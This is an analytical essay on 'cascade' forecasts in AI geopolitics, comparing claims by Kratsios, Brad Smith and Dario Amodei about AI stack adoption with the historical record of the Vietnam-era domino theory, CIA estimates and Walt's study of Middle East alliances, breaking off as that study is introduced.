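# Cascade predictions in AI geopolitics: their historical record and their effect on policy

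## What a cascade prediction claims, and how it appears in AI policy

A cascade prediction is a forecast that one event will trigger a chain of similar events among other states or buyers. Statesmen have made such forecasts for centuries. In 1635 the count-duke of Olivares, chief minister of Spain, warned that if Milan, Flanders or Germany were lost, the rest of the Spanish monarchy would follow. In 1947 Dean Acheson told the American cabinet that if Greece came into the Russian orbit, it would affect Turkey, Italy, France and the whole of Western Europe. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller 1994), a study of how states choose sides, quotes both men. The most famous example is the Cold War domino theory, that if one country fell to communism, its neighbours would fall in turn. President Eisenhower put it into words in 1954.

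In AI policy, the prediction is that once one country leads in AI, or once the technology reaches a rival, allies and markets will side with the winner. Much of the argument is about the AI stack, the layers an AI service needs, from chips and data centres to models and applications. AI chips are processors that perform the huge numbers of simultaneous calculations needed to train and run a model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Export controls are legal limits on selling or transferring goods and technology abroad, often requiring the seller to obtain a licence first.

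### The claim in its holders' words

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, stated the claim bluntly on 30 July 2025, a week after the White House published its AI Action Plan. At the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, he said it would be "a really, really big problem" if most countries ran on "an AI stack that isn't American, and potentially ones of an adversary". In the transcript, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (CSIS, 2025), he explains that it matters who made the models because governments will feed them data, from tax and health records to campsite permits, in order to serve citizens.

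Taken alone, that sentence is a warning about a bad outcome, with no estimate of its likelihood. It also covers more than Chinese technology. A ministry that runs a French model has a stack that "isn't American", and Kratsios did not explain why that should trouble Washington as much as a Chinese one. His forecast draws on his experience with Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. During the first Trump administration he tried to persuade foreign ministers to remove its equipment, and found the conversations very hard. Six days before the CSIS event, he told another Washington audience that many countries found Huawei's equipment too cumbersome to replace even after hearing the security concerns, according to Meridian's *A Conversation with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*. He expects the same to happen with AI unless the United States gets there first.

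Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made a more explicit forecast to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025. He said the most important factor in the contest with China would be whose technology is "most broadly adopted in the rest of the world", as iTiger's *AI execs say US must increase exports, improve infrastructure to beat China* reported. He added that whoever gets there first "will be difficult to supplant", according to Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025). His written testimony is more cautious. *Winning the AI Race* (Smith, 2025) cites the "potential network effects" of technology markets and concludes that the contest for influence abroad "likely will be won by the fastest first mover". A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful as more people use it. Smith expects a country that standardises on China's AI platform to keep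 relying on it.

His main evidence is again Huawei, which fits his conclusion awkwardly. By Smith's own account, American and European firms such as Lucent, Ericsson and Nokia came first and defined the international standards, but Huawei later overtook them across much of the developing world with heavy investment and state subsidies. The argument works better if it covers only the race to install equipment in each country, where Huawei often was first, but then price and financing may explain the result as well as speed does. Microsoft also has a commercial stake. It was building AI infrastructure in more than forty countries, and Smith was asking the government to drop numerical caps on chip shipments to places such as Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates. None of this makes the forecast wrong, and its appeal extends beyond one company or party. At the same hearing, Senator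 Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, pressed the witnesses to speed the adoption of American AI worldwide, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" intended to start a cascade. He called it "my current guess" at the best approach, and noted in a footnote that "entente strategy" was also the title of a then-forthcoming paper from the research organisation RAND that set out roughly the same strategy. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment. It would use the resulting lead to build military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to a growing number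 of countries in exchange for backing its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei hoped that "more and more of the world" would side with the coalition, until its isolated adversaries found it better to stop competing and accept the same terms.

Amodei says that this strategy could "optimistically" lead to a lasting democratic advantage, but that it would be very difficult. The plan relies on a cascade, so its success depends partly on whether leads of this kind attract followers. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calling it fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. The Decoder reports that Amodei has since added a condition in his January 2026 essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", where he asks democracies to use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic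 adversaries.

### Trigger, link and end state

Each of these claims has a trigger, a mechanism that spreads its effect from one country to the next, and an end state.

| Holder | Trigger | Link | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kratsios at CSIS | Countries adopt a stack that is not American | Replacing the stack becomes too cumbersome | Governments run on models that an adversary may have made |
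| Smith | One country's firms reach foreign buyers first | Network effects and continued reliance on one platform | Latecomers cannot dislodge the leader |
| Amodei | Democracies gain a clear lead in powerful AI | Benefits for those who join and a superior force facing those who resist | Adversaries give up the contest |

Disputes about such forecasts are usually about the link between the first event and the predicted outcome. Someone can agree that China will sell a lot of AI abroad, and that a world dependent on Chinese AI would be bad, but doubt that the sales would lead to dependence. Four links recur in the historical cases and in the AI debate.

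A state may join the stronger side because it fears being on the losing one or because it expects a reward. Amodei's plan relies on both, which he calls the stick and the carrot.

Credibility is others' belief that a state will keep its commitments. In a cascade that runs through credibility, a retreat in one region leads allies in another, largely unrelated region to doubt the promises made to them. McCallion (2024), a critic of this belief, finds in *The Domino Theory refuses to fall* that it persists in both American parties, as the view that the country's vital interests depend on its seeming willing to fight however minor the stake or distant the battlefield. Smith makes a similar argument about commerce in his testimony. He argues that foreign customers need confidence in "sustained and uninterrupted access" to American components and services, and that limits on supply may lead them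 to seek other suppliers.

Market lock-in occurs when leaving a technology costs more than staying with it, even if a better one exists. A government may keep paying a supplier it dislikes and does not fear, because its staff, software and records all fit the old system. In AI, the strength of lock-in probably depends on the layer of the technology, since a ministry can swap one model for another more easily than it can replace a data centre full of chips.

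Diffusion to adversaries is the spread of a technology to rival states by sale, smuggling, copying or their own development. The fear is that a shipment or a leak will strengthen a rival, and that this will affect everyone the rival can threaten or supply. This gives governments a reason to restrict sales, which conflicts with the lock-in argument for selling widely and soon. Kratsios told the CSIS audience that everyone in the world should be using American technology, but also that the most advanced chips must stay out of China. Both aims can be met only if exporters can tell their customers apart. He proposed to do this by making data-centre operators check who their customers are and by monitoring the scale of training runs, since very large ones are easy to spot.

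The end state of a cascade prediction needs to be defined as carefully as the link, because "winning" has several meanings. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) distinguishes between a military victory, an economic victory and a sphere of influence built on conditional access to AI. A large share of foreign sales would be most of an economic victory but might contribute little to a military one.

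### Balancing, bandwagoning and hedging

Whether a chain reaction follows depends on what the other states do when one state pulls ahead. Political scientists have names for three responses.

Balancing means joining with others, or arming, against the state that seems most threatening, much as small shopkeepers form a buying group to match the prices of a new supermarket nearby. Bandwagoning means siding with the stronger or rising state, from fear or for gain, much as a local politician endorses a candidate once the polls show who will win, hoping for a post afterwards. Some scholars define bandwagoning more narrowly. Stephen Walt, whose work shaped the debate, used the word for alignment with the source of danger, and Schweller objects that this leaves out states that join the stronger side willingly for gain. The broader meaning suits AI better, since a government that buys the leading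 country's chips usually does so because it wants them, not because it has been threatened.

Many policy choices depend on whether states more often balance against a powerful state or bandwagon with it. Schweller reasons that if they balance, conquerors do not gain, and a great power that rushes to defend distant places wastes its effort or even turns the locals against it. If they bandwagon, one loss does lead to others, and it may be worth fighting for places of little value in themselves. Technology policy depends on a similar question. A small early lead in sales is worth a large subsidy if buyers flock to the leader, but a hard sell may encourage buyers who worry about depending on the leader to build their own technology.

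Hedging means keeping useful ties with both rivals so as not to depend on either. Kuik (2025), in *The Feasibility and Future of Middle-state Hedging*, reports a growing consensus among scholars that the term describes middle states' policy towards China better than either of the other two. Kuik (2026), in *Theorizing Hedging*, calls it the most common behaviour of all states below great-power rank when the future is uncertain. That would count against cascade predictions in general, but the concept is loosely defined. The definitions collected in *Spatiotemporal evolution of hedging effects in Asia-Pacific countries amid Sino-US competition* agree on little more than that hedging mixes several policies, so the term can cover almost any country that trades with both sides.

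A state also cannot always hedge between the United States and China. Leicht expects the two powers' choices to determine how much room others have to do so. If they share their best systems only with trusted partners, middle powers must pick a patron. If they sell AI roughly as producers sell oil, a middle power with money or a useful niche can deal with both, somewhat as India has done.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

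The sociologist Mark Granovetter built the standard model of how one actor's choice sets off another's. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) describes a hypothetical crowd of 100 people in a square, each deciding whether to join a riot. A person joins once the benefits of joining outweigh the drawbacks, and that person's threshold is the number of others who must join before this happens.

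The crowd can be replaced with ten states, each deciding whether to adopt one country's AI stack, with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The state with threshold 0 adopts first. That is enough for the state with threshold 1 to adopt, those two are enough for the state with threshold 2, and the process continues until all ten have adopted. If only the second state's threshold is raised, from 1 to 2, the first state still adopts, but every other state now needs at least two adopters and there is only one, so the cascade stops there.

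Let *n* be the number of states that have already adopted and F(*n*) the number whose threshold is *n* or less. After the next round, F(*n*) states will have adopted, and the process stops when F(*n*) = *n*. With the original thresholds, F(*n*) is *n* + 1 until every state has adopted. After the change, F(1) = 1, so adoption stops at one state. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the general rule that a cascade takes in a whole group only if F(*n*) > *n* for every *n* smaller than the group's size.

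The average threshold in the example moves only from 4.5 to 4.6. An analyst who interviewed all ten governments would have found the two groups almost identical, so Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals want from what the group did. We cannot conclude that states were hostile to the leader because no cascade occurred, or that they were keen because all of them joined. The model also gives some support to people who want governments to act early, because one well-chosen deal can start a cascade and one well-chosen counter-offer can stop it. In the example, a subsidy that brings in the second state raises the number of adopters to two, which is enough for the third state to join, and the remaining seven then follow.

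Real decisions are less mechanical than those in Granovetter's model. When Macy and Evtushenko let individuals sometimes act before their threshold was met, or fail to act after it, much of the fragility disappeared, because someone who joined early could bring the total up to the next person's threshold. This effect was much stronger in large groups, however, and few states matter in a technology contest. A more serious limit here is that Granovetter's actors have exactly two options, so his model can't represent a state that buys American chips and runs Chinese open-weight models on them.

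A long chain of events can be unlikely even when each step is likely. Suppose a forecast needs five things to happen in turn: a rival's firms offer a competitive stack, several countries buy it, those countries find it too costly to leave, their neighbours copy them, and the rival turns their dependence into political influence. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of getting through two steps is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. It falls to 51% after three, 41% after four, and about 33% after all five, so the forecast is about twice as likely to fail as to come true. For the full chain to be more likely than not, each step would need a probability above about 87%.

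The 80% figure is invented, and the calculation does not settle what to do. A one-in-three chance of a grave loss can justify an expensive precaution. The first three steps may do damage even if the fourth never happens, and there may be other routes to the same outcome, which would make it more likely. But the calculation does show why a chain of plausible steps should not be treated as a single plausible step.

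### How to test a cascade forecast

For any such forecast, whether it concerns Indochina or data centres, a reader can ask what exactly the forecaster predicted, by when, what happened, and whether policy changed the outcome.

A forecast is self-defeating if it fails because people acted on it to prevent what it predicted. Such a failure is only weak evidence against the reasoning behind the forecast. But governments nearly always did something, so a defender can claim that any failed forecast was self-defeating. The claim that policy prevented a cascade therefore needs its own evidence. The claim is stronger if states that were about to change sides stayed after receiving help or a guarantee. It is weaker if states held firm where nobody intervened, or if the feared trigger happened anyway and no chain followed.

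The date matters because a forecast without one can always come true later. Kratsios said only "over time", Smith wrote that a country would rely on its platform "in the future", and Amodei gave no year by which the adversaries would come to terms.

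## Southeast Asia, 1954 to 1979: the original domino forecast

In early 1954 France was losing a war for Indochina, its colony in what are now Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Its opponent was the Viet Minh, a Vietnamese independence movement led by the communist Ho Chi Minh. That July a peace conference in Geneva split Vietnam into a communist north and a non-communist south. The United States backed the south, sent large combat forces in 1965 and withdrew the last of them in 1973. North Vietnam conquered the south in April 1975.

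American leaders fought in Vietnam largely because of what they thought would happen elsewhere if South Vietnam fell. It fell despite their efforts, so the following years are an unusually good test of their forecast.

### Eisenhower's row of dominoes

On 7 April 1954, Eisenhower told a reporter that Indochina mattered to the free world for three reasons (Eisenhower, 1954, *The President's News Conference*). It produced tin, tungsten and rubber. Its people might pass under a dictatorship, after Asia had already lost some 450 million people to communism. Its loss might also start a chain of further losses, which he called the "falling domino" principle. He said that if you knock over the first domino in a row, it is a "certainty" that the last "will go over very quickly".

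If Indochina fell, Eisenhower said, Burma, Thailand, the Malay peninsula and Indonesia would follow in that order. Their loss would threaten the island chain of Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines, and then Australia and New Zealand. Japan would also lose the region it needed for trade and would have to turn to the communist countries "in order to live". His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had raised similar worries nine days earlier about military bases and the food supply of Japan and India, according to the *Pentagon Papers Part V A Vol IB*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the Vietnam War.

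Eisenhower's forecast for Japan rests on trade, and it could be wrong even if every country on the mainland fell, since a communist Malaya would still need customers for its tin and rubber. He gave no mechanism for the rest of the region. He did not explain how the loss of Indochina would bring down Burma, or why Indonesia, across the sea, would follow Malaya. The domino comparison hides this gap because dominoes are identical, stand close together and cannot brace themselves.

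The predicted chain of communist victories seemed more plausible to people who thought one power was driving it. In Foreign Affairs' *America and Vietnam*, the historian George Herring writes that American officials saw Ho and the Viet Minh from the outset as instruments of a Soviet drive for world domination. On that view, a victory in one country would free the same opponent to attack the next. Herring also notes that Vietnam was the only former European colony in Asia where communists led the nationalist movement. This should have weakened the forecast, because a party that had won by leading the fight for independence could not simply repeat the method in Thailand, which had never been a colony, or in Indonesia, where other nationalists had already won independence.

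Eisenhower acted more cautiously than his metaphor suggests. At the same news conference, he said that no outside country could help unless it was doing something the local people wanted, and that no nation should handle the problem alone. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on his remarks of 29 April, three weeks later, records that he spoke of steering between the unacceptable and the unattainable in Indochina. His government was trying to assemble a coalition, so the domino statement was partly meant to prevent the outcome it predicted. The coalition did not form in time to prevent the French defeat.

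The Geneva settlement then gave half of Vietnam to the communists, and no chain of communist takeovers followed over the next decade. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because the United States was propping up the south throughout. The events of 1975 are a better test.

### The 1964 memorandum

In June 1964 the South Vietnamese government was in serious trouble, and officials in Washington were discussing air attacks on the north. The CIA's Board of National Estimates examined the domino principle. The board consisted of senior intelligence officers, retired ambassadors and generals, and outside scholars. Its chairman, Sherman Kent, sent the board's answer to the agency's director on 9 June in the memorandum *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a 'Domino Effect'* (1964).

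The board expected an American defeat to have a "simultaneous, direct effect" on every country in the Far East, rather than to spread from one country to the next. In a chain, Malaysia's fall depends on Thailand's, so saving Thailand saves every country behind it. In the board's account, each government reacts to the American defeat according to its own situation, so saving or losing Cambodia would make little difference to the Philippines.

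A common shock can be as severe as a chain of collapses, since it could frighten ten governments at once, but the board expected a fairly mild one. It judged that only Cambodia might quickly succumb and that any further spread of communism would take time, during which the situation could turn against the communists. The United States also based its military strength in the region on the islands from the Philippines to Japan, not on the mainland. As long as the United States could use those bases, it could probably still deter China and North Vietnam from open attack.

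The country forecasts were specific:

- In Cambodia, the ruler, Prince Sihanouk, would move faster towards an accommodation with the communists, whose victory he already considered inevitable.
- Thailand would "almost certainly" shift towards neutrality and cooperate less with the United States.
- Indonesia, then in an armed confrontation with Malaysia, would feel bolder in trying to crush it.
- In the Philippines, nationalists would press for limits on American bases, but government policy would not change under the administration then in office.
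- Taiwan's leaders would lose heart, but would probably not seek terms with Beijing.
- Japan would see more neutralist feeling and would make a few concessions over American bases, with no major change of policy.

*SNIE 63.1 4 55*, an intelligence estimate from 1955, had already made similar country-by-country forecasts of how Asian governments would react to an American withdrawal. It predicted that the Philippines, South Korea and Taiwan would stay allied with the United States but doubt its protection. Its forecast for Indonesia was closer to Eisenhower's, with the country drifting towards the communist bloc as communism spread on the mainland.

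Kent's board wrote that the loss of South Vietnam and Laos would be "profoundly damaging" to the American position, chiefly because Washington had committed itself to them so "persistently, emphatically, and publicly". The board accepted that credibility was at stake, but thought that American policy after the defeat would strongly affect how far each country moved. Its reasoning also supports an argument against escalation. If public commitment is what makes a defeat damaging, each new promise to South Vietnam increased the harm that failing there would do.

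The paper reached the people making the decisions. William Bundy, a senior State Department official, included it in the documents for a meeting in the secretary of state's conference room on 15 June. Within fourteen months the United States was bombing North Vietnam and had decided to send another 100,000 troops to South Vietnam.

### The estimates of 1967 and 1968

During the war, officials seldom returned to the question. Lawrence (2011), in *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam*, finds only one detailed official study of what defeat would mean between the escalation of 1965 and the end of Lyndon Johnson's presidency in January 1969. Richard Helms, the CIA's director, sent the 33-page paper to Johnson on 12 September 1967. Helms promised that no other official would see it and added, "We are not defeatist out here." The paper drew on the opinions of more than thirty CIA officials.

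The analysts assumed that the war would end in a negotiated settlement that would bring the communists to power in South Vietnam, perhaps within a year. They expected Laos and Cambodia to go communist too. Non-communist forces in Malaya, Burma, the Philippines and Indonesia would stay in control if the United States gave them fresh reassurance, and Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would remain on the American side. Most Europeans would understand that the United States had a far larger stake in Europe than in Vietnam, and the Soviets would act with "their usual caution". Overall, the analysts thought the risks were "probably more limited and controllable than most previous argument has indicated".

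The State Department's *Editorial Note* on this paper reports that the analysts described permanent damage to the United States abroad and then softened their conclusions. Lawrence reads them as denying that the damage would be permanent. The passages he quotes favour his reading, since the analysts observed that great powers had "repeatedly absorbed setbacks" without permanently losing their role in the world.

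Eight days after Helms sent the paper, Johnson and his national security adviser, Walt Rostow, gave Australian journalists nearly the opposite forecast. The historian Lloyd Gardner describes the meeting in his introduction to the National Intelligence Council's *Estimative Products on Vietnam 1948-1975* (2005). Rostow predicted that withdrawal would first cause a political crisis in the United States, which would produce a powerful isolationism. The Soviet Union and China would exploit the turmoil, and NATO "could never hold up".

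A fuller estimate, the CIA's *Southeast Asia After Vietnam* (1968), followed in November 1968, with the intelligence branches of the State and Defense departments taking part. It assumed a settlement that would let the communists take over the south within a year or two. It estimated that if the takeover took five or ten years, the effects elsewhere would be muted or even lost among other events.

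They doubted that the local communist parties could exploit the victory. In 1948 and 1949, as newly independent governments were appearing in the region, Moscow and Beijing had called for armed revolt. That had made local communists look like enemies of national independence, except in Vietnam, where they led the independence movement. By 1968 the Malayan party had fewer than 1,000 fighters, sheltering on the Thai side of the border. The Huks, once a serious rebel force in the Philippines, had an armed core of about 150 and lived by extortion. About 1,500 insurgents in northeastern Thailand were on the defensive.

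These analysts saw the main danger as a mood of "defeatism and resignation" in which governments cut their ties with the United States to placate the communist powers. They did not rule this out, but they expected leaders to wait and see what Washington did next. They also thought, much as Rostow did, that American reactions to the defeat might matter as much as the defeat itself.

The Army and Air Force intelligence chiefs dissented, and their representatives argued that the estimate "seriously underestimates" the effect of a communist success. They expected Laos and Cambodia to fall under communist domination fairly soon, and the other mainland governments to seek an accommodation in the long run "regardless of US assurances". The Navy's representative expected Thailand to start adjusting to the new situation after the takeover.

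### What happened to each country

The table compares these forecasts with the situation at the end of 1979.

| Country | Eisenhower, 1954 | Intelligence papers, 1964 to 1968 | Outcome by the end of 1979 | Closer forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laos | Falls with Indochina | Loss assumed in 1964; communist takeover expected in 1967 | Communist government from December 1975 | Both right |
| Cambodia | Falls with Indochina | Possible quick fall (1964); communist takeover (1967) | Communist Khmer Rouge in power from April 1975; Vietnam invaded in December 1978 | Both right about communist rule |
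| Thailand | Falls | Turns neutral (1964); probably keeps its American tie at first (1968) | Recognised Beijing in 1975; American forces left in 1976; opposed Vietnam in 1979 | Intelligence papers, in part |
| Burma | Falls | Little change | Remained neutral | Intelligence papers |
| Malaysia and Singapore | Fall with the peninsula | Non-communist forces stay in control (1967) | Non-communist | Intelligence papers |
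| Indonesia | Falls | Grows bolder against Malaysia (1964); stays anti-communist (1967 and 1968) | Anti-communist and a partner of Malaysia | The papers of 1967 and 1968 |
| Philippines | Under threat | More pressure on American bases, no change of policy (1964) | Recognised Beijing in 1975; American bases stayed | Intelligence papers, in part |
| Taiwan | Under threat | Disheartened, but no deal with Beijing (1964) | No deal with Beijing | Intelligence papers |
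| Japan | Pushed towards the communist countries by trade | More neutralist feeling, no major change (1964) | Remained an American ally | Intelligence papers |

Of the five places in Eisenhower's mainland sequence, counting Indonesia, only Indochina went communist. The forecasts in the intelligence papers were much more accurate, but they were also easier to make. The papers were written ten or more years later, and those from 1967 and 1968 came after the destruction of the Indonesian communist party, which removed the most dangerous case.

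The analysts also misjudged how the war would end. In 1967 they thought a spectacular military defeat almost certainly would not happen, and in 1968 they set aside a military collapse as unlikely. A settlement came in January 1973, but South Vietnam fell to a conventional invasion two years later. Lawrence calls the 1967 account of the ending "remarkably prescient", which is too generous. The consequences were mild even though the defeat was more sudden and humiliating than the analysts had assumed, which strengthens the evidence for their main conclusion.

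The CIA judged the neighbours well but was sometimes wrong about Vietnam. Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers* recounts how the agency's director rejected a gloomy draft estimate in February 1963. The final version, issued that April, stated that communist progress "has been blunted", but a political crisis ended that optimism within weeks.

#### The countries that fell

Laos and Cambodia are the best evidence for the domino theory, since both had communist governments within eight months of the fall of Saigon, the South Vietnamese capital. But South Vietnam's fall cannot have caused Cambodia's, because the Khmer Rouge took the Cambodian capital on 17 April 1975, thirteen days before Saigon fell.

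A defender can plausibly reply that both governments depended on American support and collapsed as it shrank, but that is a shared cause, much like the direct effect that Kent's board expected. The three countries were also one battlefield. North Vietnamese troops had operated in Laos and Cambodia for years, and according to the 1968 estimate, regular North Vietnamese forces were the backbone of the Laotian insurgency. They did not have the same presence in Malaysia or Indonesia, so their advance into neighbouring territory is little evidence of what would happen in countries they could not reach.

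#### The countries that moved towards Beijing

Thailand and the Philippines opened diplomatic relations with China within about two months of the fall of Saigon. Thailand also asked American forces to leave, and they had left by mid-1976. These moves are the closest example in the record of bandwagoning outside Indochina. They fit the 1964 forecast of Thai neutrality and give some support to the military dissenters of 1968.

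But President Nixon had visited Beijing in 1972, and Malaysia had recognised China in 1974, both before Saigon fell. By 1975 a government that improved relations with China was following the United States as much as deserting it. China was also falling out with Vietnam, the neighbour Thailand feared most, so accommodating one communist power gave Thailand some help in balancing against the other.

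Later events favour the second interpretation. In December 1978 Vietnam invaded Cambodia, overthrew the Khmer Rouge and brought its army to the Thai border. Thailand responded by working with China. If fear of the winner made states join it, Thailand should have come to terms with Hanoi instead. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), founded in 1967 by Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, called for the withdrawal of foreign troops from Cambodia. Its members then campaigned at the United Nations to deny the Vietnamese-backed government Cambodia's seat. This policy meant giving diplomatic support to the Khmer Rouge, whose rule had killed well over a million people.

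#### War between communist states

In February 1979 China invaded northern Vietnam and fought there for about a month. Vietnam had moved closer to the Soviet Union, China's rival, and had attacked China's Cambodian ally. The war ended a four-year transformation of relations among Vietnam, China and the Soviet Union. *The Soviet Union in the Sino-Vietnamese strategic triangle (1975–1979)* (Luu and Vu, 2026) examines this transformation and the Soviet role in it.

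The 1968 analysts had partly predicted this. They thought Hanoi would more likely use a victory to assert its independence from China than to join it in subverting the region, and that old distrust could then seriously strain relations between the two. The outcome counts heavily against the original theory, in which each communist victory would add to the strength behind the next. Victory instead removed the American enemy that had held the communist states together, and within four years three of them were at war with one another. In a later count of alliances in the Middle East, Stephen Walt also found that states allied against a threatening power more often than they allied with it.

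### What Soviet leaders concluded

The domino theory also had a worldwide version, based on American credibility. American leaders feared that Moscow would take a retreat from Vietnam as proof of weakness and then test more important commitments. Nixon often cited America's reputation as the main reason to avoid defeat, and as Saigon fell, senior officials openly worried that American credibility would collapse around the world, according to the History News Network.

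Whether that happened depends on what Soviet leaders believed. In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), the political scientist Ted Hopf studied the lessons they drew from conflicts in the Third World. He used public sources, including leaders' speeches and the published work of Soviet journalists and foreign-policy specialists, and looked for the inferences that deterrence theory predicts. Under that theory, a rival holds back when it expects resistance, so failing to resist in one place invites challenges in others. Soviet observers should therefore have concluded from an American defeat that the United States would not defend other places and that its allies would start to desert it.

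Hopf compares Soviet gains (Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua) with Soviet losses (Ghana in 1966, the Middle East between 1967 and 1980, and Grenada in 1983). The comparison is sensible because a theory about reputation should predict different lessons from American defeats and American successes. Hopf treats Vietnam as a crucial case because the United States had staked more on it than on any other conflict in the group, so if a defeat anywhere could destroy American credibility, this one should have. He concludes that the theory fails the test, since Soviet leaders did not infer from Vietnam that they could safely challenge American commitments elsewhere. He argues that fighting in the Third World to impress Moscow was therefore unnecessary and even counterproductive.

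Public statements are an imperfect guide to private beliefs. Soviet leaders had reasons to flatter their own side, which makes Hopf's result more convincing, because a propagandist would gladly have announced that America's allies were about to abandon it. But during the détente of the 1970s Soviet leaders also had reasons not to sound threatening, which makes the result less convincing, because they may have kept such predictions private.

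Soviet actions after 1975 are harder to reconcile with his conclusion. Dunn's *Soviet Involvement in the Third World*, a study for the US Army, lists successes of pro-Marxist forces in Angola, Ethiopia and South Yemen as well as in Indochina. The Soviet Union and Cuba intervened in Angola within months of the fall of Saigon, and Congress, weary of foreign wars, cut off American aid to their opponents. This is the strongest evidence for Rostow's forecast that defeat would weaken American resolve at home and that rivals would take advantage.

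These conflicts also had local causes that did not depend on Vietnam. The Portuguese empire collapsed in 1974, leaving Angola to rival armies, and Ethiopia had its revolution the same year. The defeat in Vietnam probably affected how willing the United States was to respond, and Soviet leaders could see that. But they could expect Congress to stay out of Angola without expecting the United States to abandon West Germany or Japan. NATO survived, and Lawrence judges that the radical gains in the Third World amounted to little in the long run.

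Scholars still disagree about whether a state's past behaviour makes its threats more or less credible. Harvey and Mitton (2016) place Hopf among the sceptics, who think that credibility depends on power and interests instead. A narrower finding is enough to undermine the domino theory: a reputation for staying out of minor wars can be real without spreading to major commitments, as the worldwide cascade required.

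### Did the war buy time?

Rostow later argued that the dominoes stood in 1975 because the United States had resisted communism in the region for the previous decade. Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's prime minister throughout the war, made the same case in his memoirs. He wrote that communist insurgents threatened Thailand, Malaysia and the Philippines in 1965, and that without American intervention those countries' will to resist would have melted away. In his view, the war failed in Vietnam but gave its neighbours time to grow stronger. If they are right, the domino forecast helped prevent the outcome it predicted, and its score in the table above is unfair.

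The argument is that Southeast Asia was in much better shape in 1975 than in 1965, and that the war was the reason.

The evidence for the improvement is strong, and a comparison in the 1968 CIA estimate supports Lee and Rostow. The estimate describes 1964 and 1965 as a time when the Viet Cong, the communist fighters in South Vietnam, were winning steadily and China was making rapid progress with modern weapons. In Indonesia, President Sukarno and the powerful communist party were taking charge together and bullying the new Malaysian federation. By 1968 China was in disorder, Sukarno had lost power, the Indonesian army had crushed the communist party, and the Vietnamese communists had suffered terrible losses. The region would have been more frightened by a defeat in 1965 than it was by the actual defeat ten years later. According to the estimate, rapid growth had also made Thailand, Malaysia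 and Singapore more stable, so extra years were worth having.

The American war clearly caused only one of those changes, the Vietnamese losses. China's disorder came from Mao's Cultural Revolution. Indonesia, by far the largest country in Southeast Asia, matters most to Lee's case. Its army destroyed the communist party in 1965 and 1966, in massacres that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Lee's case would be much stronger if records showed that the generals acted because American troops had arrived in Vietnam, or that they would otherwise have compromised with the communists. The known events better fit a purely domestic struggle among the army, the party and an ageing president, which would weaken the case, since the crackdown began after rebels murdered six army generals in a failed attempt to seize power.

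The timing of events in Malaysia and the Philippines also counts against the argument. British and local forces had largely beaten the Malayan insurgents by 1960, and the Huk rebellion in the Philippines had collapsed in the 1950s, so neither government needed a war in Vietnam to defeat its insurgency.

The war may have increased the danger in Thailand and Cambodia. The 1968 drafters thought that communist activity in Burma, Thailand and Cambodia had grown partly because of the war. They believed that Beijing and Hanoi had probably sped up the Thai insurgency in 1965 to make Washington fear a second front. The more serious case is Cambodia, where the Khmer Rouge operated only sporadically in 1968, in small armed bands. Two years later a coup removed Sihanouk, the fighting in Vietnam spread across the border and American bombing intensified. By 1975 the Khmer Rouge ruled the country. Historians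 dispute how much the bombing helped them, but it is hard to argue that the war gained time for Cambodia.

Kent's memorandum offers another check, because his board considered almost exactly the situation Lee describes, a communist victory in the mid-1960s. The board expected a neutral Thailand, a more aggressive Indonesia and a shaken Japan, but no rapid series of communist takeovers. This was only a forecast, and the board could not know how the struggle inside Indonesia would end. But it shows that well-informed people in 1964, without hindsight or a war record to defend, thought the neighbours could survive.

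The political scientist Jerome Slater rejected the "bought time" argument in a 1993 article on the domino theory and Vietnam. He held that the neighbours' fate depended on their own politics and the strength of their nationalism, so they would not have fallen even if South Vietnam had fallen in 1965. The small size of most local communist parties supports him. Indonesia's party was the exception. It had millions of members and the favour of President Sukarno, and it might conceivably have come to power. But it had gained both without a communist victory in South Vietnam, and a takeover would have depended far more on Sukarno's support than on events in Vietnam.

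## Middle East alliances, 1955 to 1979, and the dispute over how often states join the stronger side

Most of Vietnam's neighbours did not side with the winner after 1975, but one region after one war cannot show how states usually behave. To find out, some scholars have counted alliances in the Middle East and among the great powers, and others have measured how much of a political change in one country passes to its neighbours. Their answers differ, largely because they measure different things.

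### Walt's survey

Stephen Walt's *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) covers the Middle East from 1955 to 1979, when the United States and the Soviet Union were competing for allies there. The Arab states were also competing with one another, and several feared Egypt, whose president until 1970, Gamal Abdel Nasser, wanted to lead the Arab world. Governments changed partners often, which gave Walt many decisions to compare.

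Walt examined 36 alliances, which involved 86 decisions by states to join. He included informal security cooperation as well as treaties, since some of the closest partnerships, such as the one between the United States and Israel, had no alliance treaty. For each decision, he used the diplomatic record to judge which state the government feared most and whether it had joined that state or opposed it. He writes in the book's introduction, *Exploring Alliance Formation*, that balancing was "far more common than bandwagoning".

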